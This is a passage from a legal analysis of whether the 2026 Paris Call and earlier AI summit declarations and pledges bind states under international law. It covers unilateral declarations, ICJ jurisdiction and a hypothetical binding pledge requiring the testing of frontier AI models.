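The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security has the strongest wording of the series. President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced it on 9 November 2026, with about fifty participants, many of them on video. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the signatories as the heads of state or government of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands, along with ten companies and several civil society organisations. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the US Treasury secretary took part but the United States did not sign. China, Google and Meta did not sign either.

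The signatories of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) "commit today" to a framework for cooperation. The full text, on Government.nl, contains three sentences that go beyond anything in the earlier declarations.

In one, the signatories "agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of our evaluations" in a standard format and to create a public repository. British, American and OAS advice to drafters is to avoid "agree" in a political text. The duty has a recognisable minimum, since a government that tested models for years and published nothing would plainly have failed to perform it. But the signatories set no date, and each can decide which findings are sensitive. "Our evaluations" also covers tests by governments, researchers and companies, so the sentence does not require any particular government to run a test.

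In another, they "commit to ensure strict compliance with rigorous safety standards", under official oversight and with independent evaluation. "Ensure" and "strict" are demanding words, but the standards are those that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise. A country therefore has nothing to enforce if it has no standards, and it can relax any it does have.

The third sentence applies only to governments. "Policy makers commit to offer secure and confidential channels" through which whistleblowers can report systemic risks on reasonable grounds without fear of retaliation. This seems the best candidate for a legal duty in any of the summit texts. It identifies who must act and what they must provide, and other governments could check whether a channel exists. But it sets no deadline, and it benefits employees more than other states. In the Nicaragua case, the ICJ took into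 account that the election pledge was meant to benefit the people of Nicaragua first. This isn't decisive, because states regularly make treaties to benefit individuals.

The whole text has a stronger claim to be a treaty than any of its predecessors. Heads of state and government signed a list of commitments, as the ministers did in Doha, and added no disclaimer. If one of them later claimed to have signed only a political statement, a court might reject that argument, as the International Court of Justice rejected Bahrain's.

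The case against treating the text as binding is stronger. Its "we" includes presidents, chief executives and campaigners, and states do not make treaties with companies. The text has no clause on entry into force, withdrawal or disputes. Anyone willing can apparently still endorse it, since the Canadian page describes it as open and "being updated". The governments' own labels also suggest a political text. The Élysée published the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) as a press release, and the Dutch government filed its copy as a "diplomatic statement".

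Even the wording and the signatories vary between official copies. In the French and Dutch versions, the signatories want immediate results in transparency, incident reporting, risk management "and verification", but the Canadian version omits verification. Compared with the Canadian list of signatories, the Dutch list adds Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain and leaves out a company, Sakana AI.

Japan's chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, said his country had decided not to sign because it was too early to prejudge any particular approach, according to Elbalad News' *رئيسة وزراء اليابان تدعو إلى تعاون دولي لمواجهة التحديات الأمنية للذكاء الاصطناعي*. Ziegler (2026) also reported in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu* that Japan's prime minister did not sign. The UK government's account of the meeting, *PM call with President Macron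 of France* (2026), mentions that its prime minister joined the call but not that he signed anything.

The Dutch ministry most likely listed every country that attended. The nine countries on its list are France and the eight whose leaders took part, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). Sierra Leone or Britain could also have joined after the first day. The Netherlands cannot bind Japan by listing it on a web page, and Japan's public denial removes any doubt. Britain would not be bound either if it left the error uncorrected for a few weeks, though a short note to the Dutch government would be prudent.

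If the Paris Call is not a treaty, a claimant could still argue that each head of government made a unilateral declaration by signing it. The usual objections to dividing a joint text into separate promises apply, since no signatory wrote its own pledge and each probably expected the others to do what it had pledged. In a message that day, Macron wrote that the meeting had obtained commitments from everyone on three priorities. This describes the joint text and adds no separate promise by France.

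Estoppel is the least promising argument for now. In early December 2026 the declaration was less than a month old, so other states had had little time to rely on it. A state would also find it hard to justify abolishing its own whistleblower channel on the ground that the Netherlands had promised one.

The Paris Call is therefore a political commitment, but it carries a greater risk of legal obligation than the earlier texts. If Norway's prime minister now told the UN that Norway was bound to open a whistleblower channel by June, a court would have a clear promise from one state and no disclaimer in the joint text to weigh against it.

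### What others have said about legal status

Outside commentators have treated these texts as non-binding, usually without applying the legal tests. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* called the Paris Call a "non-binding communiqué". Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs the University of Ottawa's Centre for Law, Technology and Society, told the Canadian broadcaster that such statements show a government's approach but do not replace regulation. He did not object to the content but doubted it would work without "teeth" and regulators to follow it up. The technology news site BetaKit found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. Stanciuc noted the lack of shared limits on risk and said that the French safety group CeSIA also thought the declaration lacked teeth.

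These complaints are mostly about enforcement, which is separate from legal force. The commentators are probably right that the declarations are not legally binding, but the lack of a regulator does not prove it.

Kihara's explanation comes closer to showing what a government thought signing would do. If Japan thought a signature would prejudge its approach, it evidently expected the text to limit its choices in some way. That limit could be purely political, since governments find it embarrassing to change a policy they have endorsed at a summit.

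The Paris Call refers to the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which the leaders of Finland and Norway launched on 21 September 2026. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* reported that 22 leaders had endorsed it and that it was not a binding regulation. The leaders asked companies to accept mandatory testing, and UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards and enable verification. A leader who calls on others to act has not promised anything on her own country's behalf, and under the International Law Commission's ninth principle she cannot create duties for other states.

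### What governments promised for themselves

Martin-Bariteau told Global News before the 2025 summit that countries tend to follow up joint statements at the national level. Individual governments have made much more definite promises around the summits than they made together. The main ones were about institutes, testing and money.

| Promise | What happened |
|---|---|
| Britain, October 2023: an AI Safety Institute | Kept. Britain renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and shifted its emphasis towards security and crime |
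| United States, November 2023: an AI Safety Institute | Kept, then changed. A new administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 |
| Britain, October and November 2023: £1.3 billion for a supercomputer and AI computing | Dropped by a new government in August 2024. It revived the supercomputer in June 2025, with up to £750 million |
| United States and Britain, April 2024: at least one joint test of an AI model | Kept. Their institutes published joint tests of an Anthropic and an OpenAI model in late 2024 |
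| Canada, April 2024: an AI safety institute | Kept. It opened in November 2024 |

The promises to create institutes were clear, public and easy to check. Vice President Kamala Harris announced the American institute in London on the first day of the Bletchley summit, when many of the interested governments had representatives in Britain. The argument that she could commit the United States on anti-satellite tests also applies to AI, because President Biden had asked her to help lead the government's work on it.

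Even so, a government's announcement that it is creating an office resembles a domestic policy decision more than a promise to other states. If the announcement were legally binding anyway, the United States would have fulfilled it by opening the institute, because Harris did not promise to keep it open for a fixed period, under one name or with one set of tasks. In 1974 the ICJ judged France by the terms it had used publicly. By that test, neither the American nor the British change of name breaks a promise, and an American decision to close the institute probably would not have broken one either.

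Britain's cancelled computing funding is the closest real parallel to the hypothetical new cabinet that stops the tests because they cost too much. Ministers had promised exact sums, and a government of another party cancelled the funding within a year. But the ministers had made their promise mainly to British researchers and companies, just as the Nicaraguan junta had promised elections mainly to Nicaraguans. A university that had prepared a building for the supercomputer had good reason to complain, but under domestic rather than international law.

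Promises between two governments are a stronger basis for a legal claim. In the Government of Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK*, the two governments "expect" their institutes to work together on reports about AI risk, but they "will also regularly exchange information" on safety standards. The change of verb looks deliberate, and a Canadian lawyer could argue that "will" marks the firmer promise. A British lawyer would reply that British officials use "will" to avoid creating a binding obligation.

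For estoppel, Canada would also have to show what it lost. If it had decided not to hire its own specialists in AI standards because it expected Britain to send information regularly, and Britain then stopped, Canada would have the beginnings of a claim. It would still have to explain how often "regularly" meant, and why a general ministerial statement entitled it to go without specialists. A joint declaration with France, which the Government of Canada also published, is looser. The two countries wrote only that they "will also collaborate" on evaluating AI models and making them safe.

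One collective plan from Seoul also succeeded because individual governments acted on it. The leaders had expressed a "shared ambition" to develop an international network for the science of AI safety. The institutes held their first network meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, and the Paris Call refers to the network by its newer name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The states carried out this ambition although it bound none of them, but their plan for risk thresholds, whose language was almost as soft, came to nothing. This may be partly because an institute can join a network without asking its government to restrict any company.

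At the November 2026 meeting, Japan refused to sign the declaration, but its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said that Japan would deepen its cooperation with other countries on risk assessment and information sharing. According to Elbalad News, she also said that Japan intended to host an international AI summit as soon as possible. Britain's prime minister offered the expertise of the AI Security Institute and said that AI would be at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. Both leaders have full authority to bind their countries, but they were only describing plans and making offers. If Takaichi had promised to share a specific number of test results by a set date, Japan could have come closer to a legal duty than the countries that signed.

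### Company pledges

Some of the most precise promises of the period came from companies. At the Seoul summit, 16 of them accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to The Logic's *AI safety institutes form network*, the companies would assess their frontier models for potential harms and set thresholds at which the risks become "intolerable". They would not develop or deploy a model if they could not mitigate those risks. They also promised to publish their safety frameworks before the Paris summit. The governments in Seoul were less specific and only planned to develop proposals.

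The law of unilateral declarations does not apply to companies. The International Law Commission's principles cover declarations "of States", and a company cannot bind itself in international law by making a declaration. A contract with a government would not change this. In the *Anglo-Iranian Oil Co.* case of 1952, the ICJ refused to treat an oil concession between Iran and a British company as a treaty, even though the British government had helped bring it about.

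Hosting the summit did not turn the companies' pledges into promises by Britain or South Korea. Under the Commission's articles on state responsibility, private conduct counts as a state's own in only a few situations, for example if the state directs or controls it, or later acknowledges and adopts it as its own. A state does not adopt a company's pledge by praising it or publishing it on a government website. In the Seoul Declaration, the leaders chose one of the weakest verbs available when they agreed to "note" the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

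The Technology Innovation Institute, one of the 16 signatories, belongs to a research council of the Abu Dhabi government, so its position is less obvious. But state ownership alone does not make an organisation's acts those of the state. Another government would have to show that the institute was a state organ, exercised governmental authority or acted on official instructions, and also that whoever signed for it could bind the United Arab Emirates. The institute signed the same text as the other signatories, most of which were ordinary companies, and that would make this harder to show.

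Companies signed the Paris Call alongside heads of government, and some of its commitments were ones that only companies could perform. Developers promised to disclose the known risks of their models and to install mechanisms for shutting models down, including during training and internal use. Their signatures have no more effect in international law than company signatures had in Seoul. However, a company that misleads customers or investors about its safety practices can be liable under ordinary national consumer protection or securities law.

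A state can itself take on a duty concerning what companies do. The commitment in the Paris Call to "ensure strict compliance" with safety standards comes close to this. If it were legally binding, France would breach it by failing to supervise the French developer Mistral, or by knowing about a violation and doing nothing, but not simply because Mistral missed a standard.

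## What a binding AI pledge would say and who could enforce it

None of the AI summit texts clearly binds a state in law. A government that wanted to bind itself could do so in two sentences. Suppose the prime minister of a country with several leading AI developers tells the UN General Assembly:

> "From 1 January 2028, no developer in my country may release a frontier AI model until our national institute has tested it. My country accepts this as an obligation under international law towards all states."

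This pledge would almost certainly be a binding unilateral declaration. As prime minister, she has the authority to commit her country, she spoke in public, and the duty is specific. She also called it a legal obligation, so a judge would not have to infer her intention from the circumstances, as the ICJ did with the French statements of 1974.

### What the country has to do

The speech creates no duty for any company, so the government must pass a statute that forbids untested releases, or use powers it already has. It also needs an institute that can carry out the tests. If parliament rejects the statute, developers may still release untested models after 1 January, and the country is in breach. Parliament's refusal would probably not excuse the breach. On Anzilotti's view of the Ihlen declaration, the prime minister had to obtain any consent she needed at home before she spoke.

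A judge would interpret the pledge restrictively. The prime minister promised that models would be tested, but not that they had to pass. A developer could submit a model, learn from the institute that it helps users break into power grids, and release it the next day without putting the country in breach. The pledge also leaves out models that a company uses only internally and foreign models that people in the country reach over the internet. "Frontier" has no fixed meaning, so the government could define it in the statute. But if the government later raised the threshold for "frontier" so far that no model qualified, other states could fairly argue that it had stopped keeping its promise.

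The country would clearly break its word if it repealed the statute while the pledge stood, exempted a favoured company, or let the institute approve models without running any tests. A ten-minute test is a harder case because the prime minister set no standard for testing, but good faith would probably rule out a test that could not discover anything.

### When a developer breaks the rule

Suppose a company defies the statute and releases an untested model. A private company's act is not normally the state's act. The prime minister promised that no developer "may" release such a model, which most naturally means that the law will forbid it. The country has kept its promise if the government had already forbidden such releases, supervised developers with reasonable care and then prosecuted the company. If she had guaranteed that no untested model would leave the country, one company's disobedience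 might have breached the promise.

The country is responsible for what its own officials do. The institute is a state body, so issuing a false test certificate would probably count as the country's act even if the director took a bribe to do it. Ministers also fail to apply the rule they promised if they take no action after learning that a company plans to skip the test.

Other states could recover little money, however. Suppose criminals use the untested model to shut down hospitals in a neighbouring country. That country must show that the missing test caused the damage. But the pledge allowed developers to release models that failed the test, so the pledging state can reply that the criminals would have obtained the model even if it had been tested.

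### Which AI states others could sue

Another state could normally sue over the pledge at the ICJ only if the country had already made a general declaration accepting the court's jurisdiction. Only a little over seventy of the 193 UN members have such a declaration in force. The United Nations' *Declarations Recognizing as Compulsory the Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice* collects the texts and records which states have withdrawn theirs.

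| State | General acceptance | Exclusions that could affect an AI case |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No. It gave notice ending its acceptance in October 1985 | Not applicable |
| China | No. In 1972 it disowned the acceptance that an earlier government had made in 1946 | Not applicable |
| France | No. It ended its acceptance in January 1974, during the Nuclear Tests cases | Not applicable |
| Britain | Yes | Disputes with present or former Commonwealth members; claims without six months' written notice |
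| Germany | Yes | Disputes about deploying its forces abroad or the military use of its territory |
| India | Yes | Disputes with present or former Commonwealth members; national security; essentially domestic matters |
| Japan | Yes, under a text of October 2015 | None that obviously concerns AI |

No state could therefore sue the United States or China over the pledge without that country's consent. A state can still file an application and invite the other side to consent. Vanuatu did this in September 2026 in its dispute with France over two uninhabited islands. Reuters' *Vanuatu tries to take island dispute with France to UN’s top court* quoted the Court as saying it would take no action until France consented.

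Britain is less exposed than it appears in the table. Canada, India and Australia cannot sue it because they belong to the Commonwealth. Germany or Japan could, but would first have to give six months' written notice of their claim and their intention to go to the Court. During those months Britain could add an exclusion for disputes about AI, with immediate effect. It has changed its terms after a lawsuit before, introducing the notice rule and excluding most disputes about nuclear weapons in February 2017, less than five months after the end of a case that the Marshall Islands had brought over nuclear disarmament. *International Court of Justice* (Duncan, 2017), the minister's written statement to Parliament announcing the change, referred to that case.

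Germany can also add exclusions at once, but it does not require six months' notice of a claim, so it would have less time to react. India could argue that licensing software is a domestic matter, but the ICJ accepted in the Nicaragua case that a state can take on an international duty about its own domestic affairs. Britain, Germany and India all exclude claims by a state that accepted the Court's jurisdiction less than twelve months earlier, so a government could not join the system just to bring one case. These declarations work only between states that have both made one, so the United States could not use Germany's to sue Germany.

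A prime minister who wanted her pledge to be enforceable could accept the Court's jurisdiction only for disputes about that pledge, as Egypt did for a pledge of its own in 1957. More recently, Equatorial Guinea accepted it only for disputes about the immunities of states, their senior officials and their property. She would have to deposit the acceptance with the UN Secretary-General, because announcing it in a speech might not be enough.

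### Whether a state without injury can complain

A country whose hospitals shut down because of an untested model has an obvious grievance. It is less clear whether a state that has lost nothing could sue just to have the promise kept.

In 1966 the ICJ refused to recognise a general right to sue in the public interest, but in 2012 it let Belgium sue Senegal over the prosecution of Hissène Habré without proving any special injury, because both were parties to the Convention against Torture. In 2022 it let The Gambia sue Myanmar under the Genocide Convention. *Identification and legal consequences of obligations erga omnes in international law*, Asada's proposal to the International Law Commission, concludes that such lawsuits now seem permissible, at least for duties a state owes to all parties to a treaty.

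The AI pledge is not a treaty. Article 48 of the Commission's articles on state responsibility seems to fit it, since any state may invoke a breach of a duty towards the international community as a whole. But the ICJ has linked such duties to "the importance of the rights involved", and Asada's examples from court decisions are mostly prohibitions of grave wrongs such as genocide, slavery and torture, so a promise to test software might not qualify.

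No court has decided whether every state could complain about a breach of this pledge, but the better argument is that they could. A government that creates a duty for itself can choose who it owes that duty to, and the prime minister chose all states. In 1974 the International Court of Justice wrote that "interested States" may require a state to respect its unilateral obligations. Almost any government could claim an interest in a model that its citizens can use online.

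The International Law Commission (2026) added the subject to its programme on 30 July and appointed Asada as Special Rapporteur. His proposal raises several questions that would matter for an AI pledge, including whether a second state can sue after another has done so. Under article 48, an uninjured state may ask the country in breach to stop and to guarantee that it will not repeat the breach, but it may claim reparation only for the benefit of those harmed.

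Even if a state has the right to complain, the ICJ can hear its case only if the other state has consented to the Court's jurisdiction. Asada points out that the Court has confirmed this several times, including in Congo's case against Rwanda. If an American president made the pledge, every other state might have a right to performance, but none could take the United States to the Court without its agreement.

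### The Marshall Islands and the missing dispute

A claimant must also show that a dispute existed before it filed the case. The Marshall Islands failed to do this when it sued Britain in April 2014, arguing that Britain had broken its duty to negotiate nuclear disarmament in good faith. The judges split eight to eight, and the court's president ended the case with a casting vote.

In the Marshall Islands' case against Britain, *Obligations concerning Negotiations relating to Cessation of the Nuclear Arms Race* (2016), the International Court of Justice held that a dispute exists only if the respondent knew, or could not have been unaware, that the applicant positively opposed its views. The Court found none of the public statements the applicant relied on sufficient, including the two that came closest to the subject. At the UN in September 2013, the Marshall Islands' foreign minister urged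 all nuclear powers to "intensify efforts" towards disarmament, which the Court did not regard as an accusation. In February 2014, the country's delegation told a conference in Nayarit, Mexico, that states with nuclear arsenals were failing to fulfil their legal obligations. This was an accusation, but the delegation did not specify what Britain had done wrong, and Britain was not at the conference, which was about the humanitarian impact of nuclear weapons.

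The Marshall Islands could not fill this gap with the lawsuit itself, because the International Court of Justice thought a respondent should have a chance to react before a case begins. The two countries' opposing votes on UN resolutions did not fill it either. The Marshall Islands could have raised the matter with British officials who visited the islands before the lawsuit.

A state that wanted to enforce the AI pledge could easily avoid this mistake by sending the country a note that identifies the model, the release date and the broken promise. A speech regretting that "some countries" release untested models would not be enough. The state does not have to negotiate first, unless either state's declaration requires it. It does not necessarily need a reply, because the Court can infer a dispute from silence when the circumstances call for a response.

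A dispute can also disappear during the case. If the country assured the Court that it would test every future model, the judges might find that the claim no longer had any object, as they did with Australia's claim in 1974. The claimant could reduce this risk by asking from the start for a ruling on the past breach and, if it had suffered damage, for compensation, which Australia had not sought.

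### Pressure outside a lawsuit, and the problem of proof

The General Assembly can ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion without the consent of the state concerned. It could ask whether the prime minister's statement created a legal obligation and what follows from a breach. The Court may decline to answer, but it gave an opinion on the Chagos Islands in 2019 although Britain had not agreed to a case about them. A similar opinion on the pledge would not bind anyone, but it would make the pledging state's legal position much harder to deny.

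Even a binding decision may not change a government's behaviour. The Associated Press's *World Court celebrates 80-year anniversary* (2026) noted that Russia was still attacking Ukraine in violation of a Court order. The UN Security Council can take measures when a state ignores a judgment, but the United States and China could each veto them.

An injured state may take countermeasures without going to court. Whether other states may do so on behalf of the international community is uncertain. In 2001 the Commission preserved their right to take "lawful measures" without deciding which measures are lawful, and it found no clearly recognised right to countermeasures. Asada recommended leaving this question out of the new project because state practice is controversial and the issue is increasingly political. Uninjured states would therefore be safer with retorsion, which is unfriendly but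 lawful conduct such as ending voluntary research cooperation with the pledging state's institute.

Anyone trying to enforce the pledge would need evidence of a breach, whichever route they chose. Australia could measure radioactive fallout from French nuclear tests on its own territory. Anyone can see that a company has released an AI model, but outsiders may not know what it cost to train or whether the institute tested it confidentially. The prime minister could have made a breach visible by promising that the institute would publish a dated certificate before each release. A missing certificate would be strong evidence that the country had broken the pledge.

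### A new government withdraws the pledge

Suppose that by 2030 developers in a rival country with no testing rule have overtaken those in the prime minister's country. Companies at home blame the eight weeks that each test takes. The opposition wins an election, and the new prime minister tells the General Assembly that the pledge ends that day. The International Law Commission's tenth principle bars a state from revoking a binding pledge arbitrarily. Whether this revocation is arbitrary depends on the pledge's terms, other states' reliance on it and any fundamental change of circumstances.

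Her lawyers would point out that her predecessor set no minimum period and never called the pledge irrevocable, and that no other state gave anything in return. The country has a serious reason for leaving because the rule no longer achieves its purpose. It delays developers who accept tests, while people everywhere use more capable models from a country that tests nothing.

Lawyers for the other side would reply that AI companies overtake one another all the time, so the first prime minister must have foreseen this. They would add that the duty has not changed much, since a test takes as long as it did before. They would also argue that the first prime minister chose the word "obligation" to reassure other states that the country would keep testing when it became inconvenient. If two neighbours had stopped testing the country's models because they trusted its institute, an immediate withdrawal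 would leave them with no tests of those models.

The other side has the better argument about changed circumstances, but that does not make the withdrawal arbitrary, because a government can have a good reason for a decision even if the problem was foreseeable. The lack of notice is much harder to defend. If the new prime minister gave a year's notice, published her reasons and kept testing the models that neighbouring states depended on until those states could do their own testing, the withdrawal would probably be lawful, though it would not excuse any breach committed before it took effect.

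She might also withdraw the country's acceptance of the ICJ's jurisdiction. That would protect the country from new cases, but not from one that another state had already filed. The United States ended its acceptance in October 1985, and the Court still decided Nicaragua's case against it the following year.

The first prime minister could have prevented much of this argument with a longer pledge:

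> "From 1 January 2028, my country will ban by law the release here of any AI model that cost over $100 million to train, unless our national institute has tested it, found that it meets our published safety standard and issued a public certificate. My country accepts this as an obligation under international law towards all states. It may withdraw this pledge by giving twelve months' notice and publishing its reasons."

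This version also covers foreign models and requires each model to pass. The fixed sum makes the rule easier to apply, although it would miss increasingly capable models as training became cheaper. The exit clause weakens the promise a little, but other governments would at least know how long they had to prepare.

### Why a state might bind itself alone, or refuse to

A prime minister can make a unilateral pledge in an afternoon by giving a speech, whereas a treaty on testing would need the agreement of rival governments, which might take years or never come. International law does not require her to have the pledge ratified, though she may still need a statute to control AI companies.

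She might also want a promise that is hard to break. Any government can abandon a policy, but one that abandons a legal obligation has to give a defensible reason and may face claims from states that relied on the promise. This could reassure other governments that fear the country will drop its safety rules as soon as its developers fall behind, and some might then adopt similar rules. The country gives up little if it plans to test its models anyway, just as France already planned to move its nuclear tests underground.

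The main reason to refuse the pledge is that other states would promise nothing in return. It would slow the country's own developers but not their foreign rivals, and some companies might move their releases abroad. The prime minister would also restrict future governments, possibly without asking parliament to approve the international commitment. Many legislators would object to that even if they liked the policy.

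She could limit the first problem by making the pledge conditional on named rivals adopting an equivalent rule, but a single rival could then release the country from its duty by refusing. Alternatively, several governments could make matching declarations on the same day. Each would stay bound if another withdrew, unless it had made its own promise conditional on the others'. Governments that wanted their promises to depend on each other would probably do better with a treaty, which could also set rules for inspections and disputes.

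Rubin's worry about the burden of the 1974 rule also remains, because cautious governments could stop making political pledges that they would have kept. This is a good reason not to treat loose remarks at press conferences as binding. It is a much weaker objection to the prime minister's pledge, because no government would accept "an obligation under international law" by accident. Other leaders could still make political promises as long as they said the promises were political.
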